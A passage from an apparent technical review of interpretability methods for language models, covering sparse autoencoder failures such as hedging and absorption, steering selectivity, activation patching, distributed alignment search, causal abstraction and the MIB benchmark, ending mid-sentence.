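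The first experiment compared linear probes with four types of autoencoder: ReLU, Top-K, SpADE and sparse shift. The ReLU and Top-K types differ in how they keep most entries at zero. SpADE activates entries according to their distance from the activation vector, and the sparse shift autoencoder learns from differences between pairs of texts. Scores for probes and SpADE held steady up to a planted correlation of about 0.5 and then declined. Probes still scored highest until the correlation reached about 0.9, when their scores fell sharply. Among the autoencoders, the sparse shift and Top-K types generally did best. A second experiment, which correlated past tense with passive voice, gave similar results.

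A simple calculation suggests why moderate correlations do so little harm. Suppose a layer contains a noisy reading of each of two concepts, x₁ = z₁ + n₁ and x₂ = z₂ + n₂. The concepts have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the independent noise terms have variance s². The best linear predictor of z₁ is then proportional to

x₁ + r·x₂, where r = ρs²/(1 + s² − ρ²)

The second reading helps because z₂ carries information about z₁ in the training data. With s² = 0.1, its weight relative to the first reading, r, is 0.06 when ρ = 0.5, 0.31 when ρ = 0.9 and 1 when ρ = 1. On uncorrelated test data, the predictor's correlation with z₁ would be 0.95, 0.91 and 0.67. A supervised method gains little from mixing the concepts as long as they sometimes occur separately and the readings contain fairly little noise.

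The sparse shift autoencoder's score stayed level even at a planted correlation of 1.0. Mueller and colleagues say that its theory predicts this. However, the uniqueness theorem requires pairs of texts in which one concept changes and the other does not, and a perfect correlation would leave no such pairs. The actual correlation may have been lower. The sampling rule they describe keeps the three sentiments equally common outside science. With four equally common domains, the correlation under this rule could not exceed about 0.58, even if every science sentence were positive. Higher values would require removing positive sentences from the other domains, and they say only that they matched each target as closely as they could.

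The researchers used four further measures to find out why the autoencoders scored well below 1. Three were high for every autoencoder, showing that a classifier given all the entries could predict the concepts accurately, that it did not need to be complicated, and that most entries were informative about only one concept. The fourth measure, completeness, was low. It is high when a single entry carries all the information about a concept. On Gemma, classifier accuracy generally levelled off only when the classifier was given about ten entries, and with the ReLU type it was still rising at ten.

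The autoencoders mostly split concepts into pieces and rarely blended different concepts. If recorded activations were a good guide to the effects of edits, steering one of these pieces should have had a weak effect on its own concept and almost none on the others.

### Steering one concept and measuring the rest

Mueller and colleagues steered with the entry that correlated best with each label. They set it to five times its highest value in the training data, decoded the result, and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction error would not count as an effect of the edit. Probes trained on uncorrelated sentences then measured the change in every label's log-odds at the language model's final layer.

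Let Eᵢⱼ be the change in label j's log-odds when the entry for label i is steered. The two main scores are

selectivity of i = |Eᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ|Eᵢⱼ|
independence of i = |Eᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ|Eⱼᵢ|

where both sums run over the labels of other concepts. For "science", the sums leave out news, fantasy and other, since making a text more scientific ought to make it less like news. Selectivity is high if steering an entry mostly affects its own label. Independence is high if a label responds mostly to its own entry. Neither score has an upper limit of 1.

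The table gives the mean scores for the three autoencoder types reported, at planted correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Autoencoder | Planted correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
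| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The scale of these scores depends on the number of labels in the sum, which here is seven to nine. An edit that affected every label equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14. With eight other labels, a selectivity of 0.25 means that the average side effect is half as large as the intended effect, while 0.84 means that it is about 15 percent as large. Some individual labels scored much higher than the mean, with a best selectivity of 1.29 and a best independence of 1.67.

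The ReLU autoencoders scored worst, but they were barely sparse. Roughly 40 to 50 percent of their entries were active on a typical input, compared with under 3 percent for Top-K. Their low scores may be due more to how they were trained than to a general weakness of ReLU autoencoders.

Raising the planted correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 had no consistent effect. Six of the twelve mean scores rose and six fell. Most of the entanglement was therefore already present at 0.1, so a hidden common cause in the extractor's data cannot be the main explanation. Each mean covers all eleven labels, so this comparison would easily miss a change confined to science and positive sentiment. However, Mueller and colleagues also found that the detailed pattern of side effects was similar at both correlations.

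The side effects have several other possible sources. The directions may overlap in the frozen network, or later layers may use one property to compute another. The edits are also very large, at five times an entry's normal maximum, so the activations may lie far from the probes' training data. The probes could then register a change in tense that would never show up in generated text. Mueller and colleagues give a few examples of generated text, which mostly change in the intended way, but they did not measure side effects in the text.

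Arad and colleagues had found that the entry that detects a concept in the input is often not the one that controls it in the output, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with entries chosen by their estimated effect on the final-layer probe. The intended effects grew, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower overall. They still steered only one entry per label, even though the information about a label was spread over about ten. Steering all of them together might be more selective.

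### Edits that add up and still interfere

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether two edits interact. They steered the entry for a label and an unrelated entry in separate runs, added the two changes in the label's log-odds, and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. At steering strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum, the two agreed with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

Edits can add perfectly and still disturb other concepts. Here are some invented changes in log-odds:

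| Edit | Science | Positive | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the science entry | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Steer the positive entry | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Steer both | +3 | +3 | +2 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the other two, so R² is 1. But the science entry changes past tense more than it changes science, and its selectivity is only 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5. Additivity means the effect of one edit does not depend on whether the other is present, but each edit can still affect any number of concepts.

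Additive effects do not imply that features operate over disjoint subspaces, although Mueller and colleagues call such features "disjoint" and draw that conclusion. In the two-neuron layer, adding w₁ changes the three readouts by (1, −1/2, −1/2), and adding w₂ changes them by (−1/2, 1, −1/2). Adding both changes them by (1/2, 1/2, −1), the exact sum, even though the directions overlap. In a linear system, even two copies of the same edit would have additive effects.

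The set-up may guarantee additivity for the sparse shift autoencoder. It was trained on the final layer, and the probes were also applied to that layer. If the edits were made there too, the changes in log-odds must add, because the decoder and the probe are both linear. The other autoencoders were trained on a middle layer, so their additivity is a finding about the layers between that one and the final layer, which could have combined the two edits nonlinearly.

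This finding is evidence against strong interactions between the tested entries, such as a later computation that responds only when a text is both scientific and positive. If effects add, researchers can also predict the effects of combined edits from those of single edits. Measuring 11 single edits would be enough to predict all 55 pairs, at least for effects that the probes can measure. Effects also add in a linear mixing graph, so one would expect high additivity and low selectivity if the edits act along overlapping directions. One would equally expect them if each autoencoder entry is a blend of perpendicular directions, which can happen without superposition in the network.

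### Dictionaries that merge correlated features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show how such blends arise. Their simplest experiment has two true features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, so the features don't interfere with each other. The sparse autoencoder has only one entry, which would ideally represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2.

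| How feature 2 depends on feature 1 | P(2 on, given 1 on) | P(2 on, given 1 off) | What the single entry learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | Feature 1 only |
| Only on when feature 1 is on | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | The same, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

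Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "hedging". It happens because squared error is lower when an entry reconstructs two features imperfectly than when it reconstructs one feature perfectly.

The amount of mixing can be estimated by leaving out the ReLU and the sparsity penalty. The best single direction is then the first principal component of the activations. Its angle θ from feature 1's direction satisfies

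tan 2θ = 2c/(v₁ − v₂)

where c is the covariance of the two features and v₁ and v₂ are their variances, with v₁ the larger. In the second row of the table, feature 1 is on a quarter of the time, which gives c = 0.0375, v₁ = 0.1875 and v₂ = 0.0475. The angle is about 14 degrees, so the direction contains one part of feature 2 for every four parts of feature 1. The trained autoencoder learned about the same proportion. The formula also gives the right sign in every row, since the mixing vanishes when the covariance is zero and reverses when it is negative.

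Steering with this dictionary entry would make the features look entangled. Adding the learned direction at strength 1 raises feature 1 by 0.97 and feature 2 by 0.24. Adding feature 1's true direction would leave feature 2 unchanged. The side effect on feature 2 is real, but it occurs because the edit uses the learned direction instead of the true one. A researcher who knew only the dictionary could not distinguish this side effect from interference in the network.

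A stronger sparsity penalty helps only when the features have a mild positive correlation. In that case, a mixed entry also activates on inputs that contain feature 2 alone, which increases the penalty. If feature 2 never occurs alone, or if the entry contains a negative amount of it, mixing does not make the entry activate more often, so the penalty does not discourage mixing.

The true features of language models are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, added 64 new entries, and continued training both the enlarged and the original version on another 250 million. If the old entries had contained pieces of the features that the new entries represent, the further training should remove those pieces, shifting the old entries' directions along those of the new ones. The hedging score is the average size of this shift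 minus the same measure for 64 random directions.

The score was positive for every autoencoder tested on Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 entries, and was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below. In one case, only one entry was added, and it responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old entry that lost the most along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

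The score falls as the autoencoders get wider, as the toy experiments predict, and this is good evidence for hedging. The slightly positive score in the widest autoencoders is weaker evidence. Learned directions tend to lie where activations vary most, so old and new entries could share some movement for reasons other than hedging, and comparing against random directions does not rule this out.

### Absorption and splitting

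In the toy experiments, an autoencoder with a dictionary wide enough for both features recovered them correctly when they were merely correlated. But when one feature occurred only together with the other, it learned the absorbed solution, as in the dog and poodle example. If the directions have length one, this solution lowers the ordinary sparsity penalty on a poodle text from 2 to √2 (about 1.41).

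Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, isolated the cause using four perpendicular features and an autoencoder with four dictionary entries. One feature was on in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made a single change, letting the second feature occur only when the first was on while keeping its overall frequency at 5 percent. The first feature's entry stopped responding whenever the second feature was present, and the second entry's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two entries were unaffected.

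In the earlier Gemma example, absorption moved a feature's causal effect from the general S entry to the entry for "short". The "short" entry is only about a fifth as aligned with a probe for the letter S as the general entry is, but it is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction. This component accounts for the effect of deleting the "short" entry. After Chanin and colleagues removed the component, deleting the rest of the entry had no significant effect.

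To count such cases, they looked for words that a probe classified correctly but that activated none of the usual entries for the letter. They counted absorption only if one other entry had a clearly larger effect on the answer than the rest and was at least slightly aligned with the probe. Every autoencoder they tested showed some absorption, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out words on which the usual entry is only weakened or several entries share the absorbed feature. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma, because after that the model has already moved the information about the first letter to a later position in the text.

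Feature splitting is a milder problem than absorption. One autoencoder had separate entries for words beginning with a capital L and a lower-case l. Both entries are easy to interpret and together they cover the concept, whereas an absorbed feature has gaps that nobody would guess from its description. Splitting still matters for steering, because changing the capital-L entry does not affect the lower-case words. Chanin and colleagues detected such splits by checking whether a classifier improved noticeably when it could use one more entry.

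### Hidden causes, hierarchy and the training objective

A hidden common cause can lead to hedging, but only by making features covary. The mixing angle depends only on the covariance and the two variances. If these are the same, the single entry blends science and positive sentiment to the same extent whether a hidden cause drives both, one causes the other, or someone selected the sentences. A blended entry is therefore no evidence for a bidirected edge.

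Absorption depends specifically on one feature never occurring without the other. This often follows from meaning or spelling, not causation. A poodle is a dog by definition, and "short" begins with S because of its spelling. Such pairs also fail Woodward's test of independent fixability if the features are properties of the text, since nobody can write "short" without writing a word that begins with S. A bidirected edge between the learned entries would misdescribe their relation in any case, because absorption makes them mutually exclusive.

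In both hedging and absorption, a pattern in the data leads the training objective to favor a misleading dictionary. Reconstruction error causes hedging and the sparsity penalty causes absorption. Changing the size of the dictionary affects the two problems in opposite ways.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the data | Any correlation | One feature occurs only with the other |
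| Part of the objective responsible | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
| Entries available | For one of the two features | For both |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |

Every comparison of widths uses the same frozen network, so a relation between two entries that changes with the width of the dictionary comes from the dictionary. Before researchers draw any arrow between two entries, a simple check is to train a narrower and a wider autoencoder on the same activations and see whether the relation appears in both. A relation that appears in both may still not come from the network, because two dictionaries trained with the same objective may share the same error.

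Dictionaries can also fail when features are neither correlated nor hierarchical. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 randomly drawn directions in 100 dimensions and a dictionary of exactly the right size. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among the learned ones. A Top-K autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of the true directions in the same setting. Superposition was equally severe in both cases, so the difference came from the extraction method.

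### Balancing the two errors

Matryoshka autoencoders were designed to reduce absorption. They contain nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest dictionary has room only for general features, and leaving gaps in them would increase its error. In a comparison of more than 200 autoencoders that Shi and colleagues summarise, widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries made absorption worse for every type except Matryoshka autoencoders. But their inner dictionaries are narrow, which produces hedging.

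Chanin and colleagues propose adjusting the weight of each nested dictionary in the training loss. Hedging makes the general entry respond more strongly when a specific feature is present, and absorption makes it respond less, so the two errors can cancel. In a toy example with one general and three specific features, giving the inner dictionary a quarter of the outer one's weight recovered the features almost perfectly. The right balance depends on how often the features occur together, and a single weight cannot always suit every group of features.

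Chanin and colleagues trained ten autoencoders on Gemma at each setting. Giving each dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved results on several standard tests, compared with both an ordinary autoencoder and an unadjusted Matryoshka autoencoder. One of those tests, targeted probe perturbation, deletes entries associated with one label and checks whether probes for other labels are affected. Results on a closely related test were better with more weight on the inner dictionaries, and the researchers could not explain why the two tests disagreed.

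Shi and colleagues report that a later audit by Chanin recommends against using either test. Both scores can fall during training, and on the second test a dictionary made of the true features with their exact values scored lower than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The improvement in the ordinary classification tests is more credible, but those tests measure only whether a concept can be read from a few entries. Testing whether the balanced entries also steer more selectively would take an experiment like that of Mueller and colleagues, with several labelled concepts measured after every edit.

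## Swapping parts of activations between inputs

Steering can push a network into states that it never reaches on its own. Researchers can reduce this risk by taking the new values from the network's own activations on another input. They can also use that input to estimate what the edited network should answer.

### Patching one prompt into another

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with two prompts about landmarks. A language model normally completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activations of one component, such as a layer's output. They then run the model on the Colosseum prompt, replace the same component's activations with the stored ones, and let the later layers run as usual. If the model now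 answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

The prompt that supplies the values is the source, and the prompt that receives them is the base. Swapping a whole component transfers everything it stores about the source, including the city, the country and the fact that the landmark is a tower. An interchange intervention can be narrower and replace only the part of the activation along one direction v of length one:

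h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

The readout along v now has the source's value, and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was in the base.

### Distributed alignment search

The useful directions rarely coincide with single neurons, so researchers have to find them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search for this purpose. They illustrate it with a two-neuron network that computes the AND of two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true):

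h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°
h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. A simple causal model of the same task has two intermediate variables, one copying x₁ and the other copying x₂, and outputs "true" if both are true.

Suppose a researcher thinks the first neuron stores the copy of x₁. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). In the simple model, taking the copy of x₁ from the source makes both variables true, so the output becomes "true". In the network, the same swap combines 0.60 from the source's first neuron with 0.94 from the base's second neuron. The sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false". This is the only mismatch among the 16 combinations of base and source, but it refutes the hypothesis. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20 degrees before swapping, the two coordinates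 are exactly x₁ and x₂, and all 16 swaps match the simple model.

Distributed alignment search learns the rotation:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a simple causal model and a number of coordinates for each variable.
2. A rotation matrix R converts the base and source activations into new coordinates.
3. The source's values replace the base's values in the coordinates for one variable.
4. The inverse of R converts the result back into activations, and the rest of the network runs.
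5. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's output matches the simple model's output after the same swap. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the fraction of swaps on which the two outputs match. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies the method as "what-then-where", because the researcher proposes an algorithm before looking for its variables in the network.

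Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The simple model checks each pair separately and then compares the results. In the network's first layer, which has 16 neurons, the search found a rotation that scored 100 percent. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60 percent, and the neuron-aligned arrangement closest to the learned rotation reached 73 percent. These scores come from the swaps used to learn the rotation, so they show that a suitable rotation exists but not how well it works on new inputs.

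A perfect score is also compatible with different accounts of what a variable means. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in BERT that appeared to store whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and swapping it between inputs produced the result the simple model predicted every time. But a further search split this subspace into parts that stored the two words themselves, with scores of up to 98 percent. BERT could therefore be storing the words and computing their relation later. The same test failed to split the equality variable in the other network, with a score of about 51 percent, close to chance.

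### The definition behind the score

The theory behind these experiments is causal abstraction. Let τ be a function that translates states of the network N into states of a simpler causal model H, and let it translate interventions too. H is a causal abstraction of N if

τ(N after intervention i on input x) = H after intervention τ(i) on input τ(x)

for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the simple model.

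In practice, researchers test only interchange interventions and compare only the final outputs. Even a perfect score on every possible swap would leave steering beyond a feature's normal range untested, because no source input supplies such a value. It would still be much stronger evidence than a good fit to recorded activations.

### More features than coordinates

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) spells out the assumption that the transformed activation consists of perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable, plus a remainder with no causal role. This matters for superposition because a layer with m dimensions can then hold at most m one-dimensional variables at once. The 3,072 features in the dictionary that Song and colleagues fitted to a 768-dimensional layer of Pythia, for example, cannot each have their own perpendicular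 subspace.

In the earlier layer with three features in two dimensions, a swap can give a feature the wrong value. This happens if the rotation's first coordinate lies along w₁ and we swap that coordinate. In the base, only feature 2 is on, so the activation is (−0.5, 0.87) and the readout of feature 1 is −1/2. In the source, only feature 1 is on, and its readout is 1. The swap raises the readout by 1.5 and gives the activation (1, 0.87), whereas an input with features 1 and 2 both on would have given (0.5, 0.87). The sparse decoder returns 1.5 for feature 1 instead of 1, because the swap replaced the interference from feature 2 along with the old value of feature 1.

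The error can also go the other way. If features 1 and 2 are both on in the source and nothing is on in the base, the same swap turns feature 1 on at half strength. A later layer whose response depends only on whether feature 1 is above 0.4 would respond correctly in both cases, so the score could be perfect even though the swap transfers the wrong amount. Errors should be smaller when few features are active and the layer is wide enough that directions overlap less.

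Researchers can test the three features one at a time, using a different rotation for each. But a causal model with three variables also predicts what happens when each value comes from a different source, and testing that prediction requires three separate coordinates. An invertible map more flexible than a rotation does not help if it returns the same number of coordinates. Englberger and Dhami's theory leaves open this case of three concepts in a plane.

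With only a few variables, swaps can show whether one variable affects another, which recordings leave undecided. If a search finds a French variable in an early layer and a Paris variable in a later one, a researcher can swap the French value between texts and see whether the Paris value changes. It should not change if the two variables are linked only by a hidden common cause. The test is reliable only if swapping the coordinates does not also transfer parts of other features.

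### A patch that works through an inactive direction

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can produce the expected answer by a route that the network does not normally use. Consider a two-dimensional activation (a, b), where later layers read only b. The source input produces (1, 0) and the base input produces (−1, 0). The inputs differ only in a, which cannot affect the output, and b is zero for both. Swapping a, b or the whole activation therefore leaves the output unchanged.

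Now swap along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The readouts are 1/√2 for the source and −1/√2 for the base, so the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2·v = (0, 1)

Later layers receive b = 1, a value that neither input produces. If positive values of b favour the source's answer, the patched variable appears to determine the answer. The difference in a sets the size of the edit, and the edit also changes b.

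Swapping along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1), which has the opposite effect. One could therefore also describe the layer as containing two effective directions that cancel whenever both change together, like the cancelling neurons in the toy network that computes absolute values.

To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 Small and indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and John gave something to someone, and should complete the sentence with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal. The MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 neurons, lies between these heads but had seemed to contribute almost nothing. Its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions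 of its activation space have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find two directions for the name's position, one in this MLP and one in the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads and adds to.

| Part swapped | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
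| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of 100 percent would leave the model with no average preference between the names, and a negative figure means that the swap strengthened the correct answer. Swapping along the MLP direction had a sizeable effect although swapping the whole MLP did not, as in the two-dimensional example. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output also shrank the effect by more than two thirds. The residual-stream direction is much better evidence of a position variable, since swapping along it flipped most answers and it lies where the earlier analysis had located the signal.

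### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such patches exist but reject the word "illusion". Their main argument uses Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which has three neurons and copies its input:

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 2h₂ + h₃

Patching the third neuron's activation from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching the activations along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect. Makelov and colleagues regard the third neuron as the faithful variable and the other direction as illusory.

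Wu and colleagues applied the test from the GPT-2 experiment to the third neuron. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. The supposedly faithful direction keeps only 20 percent of its effect and fails the test.

This figure depends on leaving the vector at its shorter length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length one would make the failure worse, but the rescaled patch gives the full output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and keeps 40 percent of its effect without rescaling. Either way, the test does not single out the suspect direction in this network, so the reply's broader point holds. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because a change of coordinates gives the illusory direction the role of the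 third neuron. They add that in GPT-2 such a change would have to mix the activations of separate components.

The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 figures differently. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2 percent of answers a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the preference measure can fall by about half without changing an answer, for instance when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one that accounts for half the shift matters even if it rarely flips an answer alone.

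Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. A direction learned this way only has to make the model return the source's answer for that pair, and it may not work for any other. Wu and colleagues think researchers should learn a direction from many examples and test it on different ones.

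Researchers still disagree about whether a direction that affects the output only under a patch belongs to the network's mechanism. A model of the network meant to predict the effects of edits has to include the direction, because its effect under the patch is real. For explaining ordinary behaviour, swapping the whole component is a useful check, and in the GPT-2 experiment the result is evidence against the MLP's involvement. This check cannot rule out two active signals that cancel, although Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

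### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the definition becomes almost empty if the alignment map can be any invertible function on each layer. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
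- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions use only values that some input can produce. The algorithms are deterministic causal models that include the whole input, so the theorem does not involve hidden common causes.

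The AND task shows why such a result is possible. For any network that solves the task and has a layer of two neurons with a different activation for each of the four inputs, some invertible map sends those four activations to the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate between two inputs always gives one of the same four points. Mapping that point back gives the activation of a real input, for which the network's output is correct. The score is therefore 100 percent even if the network has only memorised four answers.

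If an algorithm's variables can take combinations that no input produces, the map must be more flexible. Each input has a distinct activation, so the map can identify the input from its activation. It can also send each new combination to an activation that leads to the required output.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on real networks, using invertible neural networks of different depths. For indirect object identification, they used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Deep maps reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do it. Evidently, a flexible map can itself perform much of the computation that the researcher hopes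 to find in the network.

The map needed for a good match became simpler during training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100 percent throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to that level only in the fully trained model. The complexity of the map needed therefore provides information that a deep map's accuracy does not.

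Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but success is uninformative if every map is allowed. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, because a powerful enough classifier can learn to compute a property itself instead of finding it in the network's activations.

### Which matches count as explanations

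The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. The Pythia results make this restriction attractive, since the linear map succeeded only when the model had learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify it. Linear maps can also have the same problem. In one of their experiments, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. Geiger and colleagues had also found that, in random networks, a rotation could raise the score above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

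Some networks store variables nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite small recurrent networks in which the direction of a vector encodes a symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position in a sequence. They knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly, though some features in such models occupy several dimensions.

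Another response is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. This test is harder than using new sentences with familiar names, and it detects maps that have learned particular names instead of a general position variable. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that anyone could learn it from a sample.

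Geiger, Harding and Icard also ask when a part of a network represents something. They use three criteria from Harding's earlier work: the part carries information about a property, the network uses that information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first criterion, while a successful swap is also evidence of use. Misrepresentation requires a standard of correctness. If a network treats two different objects as the same and therefore answers wrongly, we can reasonably say that its sameness variable has the wrong value. But a more complicated algorithm could describe the same behaviour as correct, so saying that the variable is wrong depends on preferring a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

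Superposed features raise the same issue. Under a model with three feature variables, the two-neuron layer misrepresents all three features as absent when they cancel out. A model fitted exactly to the layer's behaviour would contain no error, but it would no longer describe the three features.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map gives the right interventions, so they do not use these criteria to reject Sutter and colleagues' matches. They deny only that every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training. Their example is a child who can tell whether two pictures of faces match. If the child has a general sameness variable, the child should also be able to match arrows pointing up or down. By this standard, the better maps for overlapping features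 are those that still work when unfamiliar combinations of features are active, because interference is most likely to cause errors then.

### Causal variables in the MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding causal variables in language models. The benchmark provides base and source prompts and a causal model that predicts the answer after each swap. It includes only prompts that the language model answers correctly without intervention.

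One task uses multiple-choice questions and a variable for the position of the correct option. If both the position and the option letters differ between the prompts, swapping the position should make the model choose the base's letter at the source's position, while swapping the answer itself should produce the source's letter. The swaps can therefore distinguish the position variable from the answer variable, which ordinary correct answers alone would not.

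For two-digit addition, the variable is whether a 1 is carried. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, a correct swap should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source has no carry. A third task is about cities, whose country, continent and language are correlated. Swapping a city's country should change the answer to a question about its country but not to one about its language.

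The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the predicted result in Llama-3.1 8B, at the best layer for each method.

| Method | Option position | Continent | Country | Language | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 91 | 83 | 64 | 70 | 65 |
| Selected neurons | 73 | 80 | 59 | 64 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 74 | 74 | 54 | 57 | 56 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 65 | 72 | 57 | 57 | 55 |
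| Whole activation | 68 | 62 | 53 | 57 | 45 |

The middle three methods learn which entries to swap but not the directions. Distributed alignment search learns directions from the causal model's predictions, so its lead is unsurprising, but its lead over selected neurons suggests that these variables lie along directions that combine neurons. This is compatible with superposition, but a rotated set of perpendicular features would produce the same pattern.

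Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons overall. In principle, an autoencoder avoids the limit of m coordinates because it has more features than the layer has dimensions. But the earlier experiments suggest that its features might still perform poorly because an autoencoder can split a concept across several features or merge correlated concepts into one. The benchmark does not test which of these happened here.

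An edit with no effect would score around 50 percent on cities, because about half of the questions concern an attribute that should stay the same. The country score of 64 is therefore modest. The attributes may also be hard to separate because a city's country almost always determines its continent, and one seldom changes without the other in the training prompts.

The poor result for the carried one is hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not use such a variable, or may store it nonlinearly. A more flexible map might raise the score, but given Sutter and colleagues' results, a higher score without a check on new kinds of input would not show that the model uses the variable.

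### Finding the inputs for which an abstraction holds

A score between chance and 100 percent may mean that a causal model is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it works perfectly on some inputs and fails on the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They build a graph of the inputs, connecting two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted result for every variable. They then search for a large group in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are connected.

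They first applied the method to a small GPT-2 model trained to compute

o₅ = (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃

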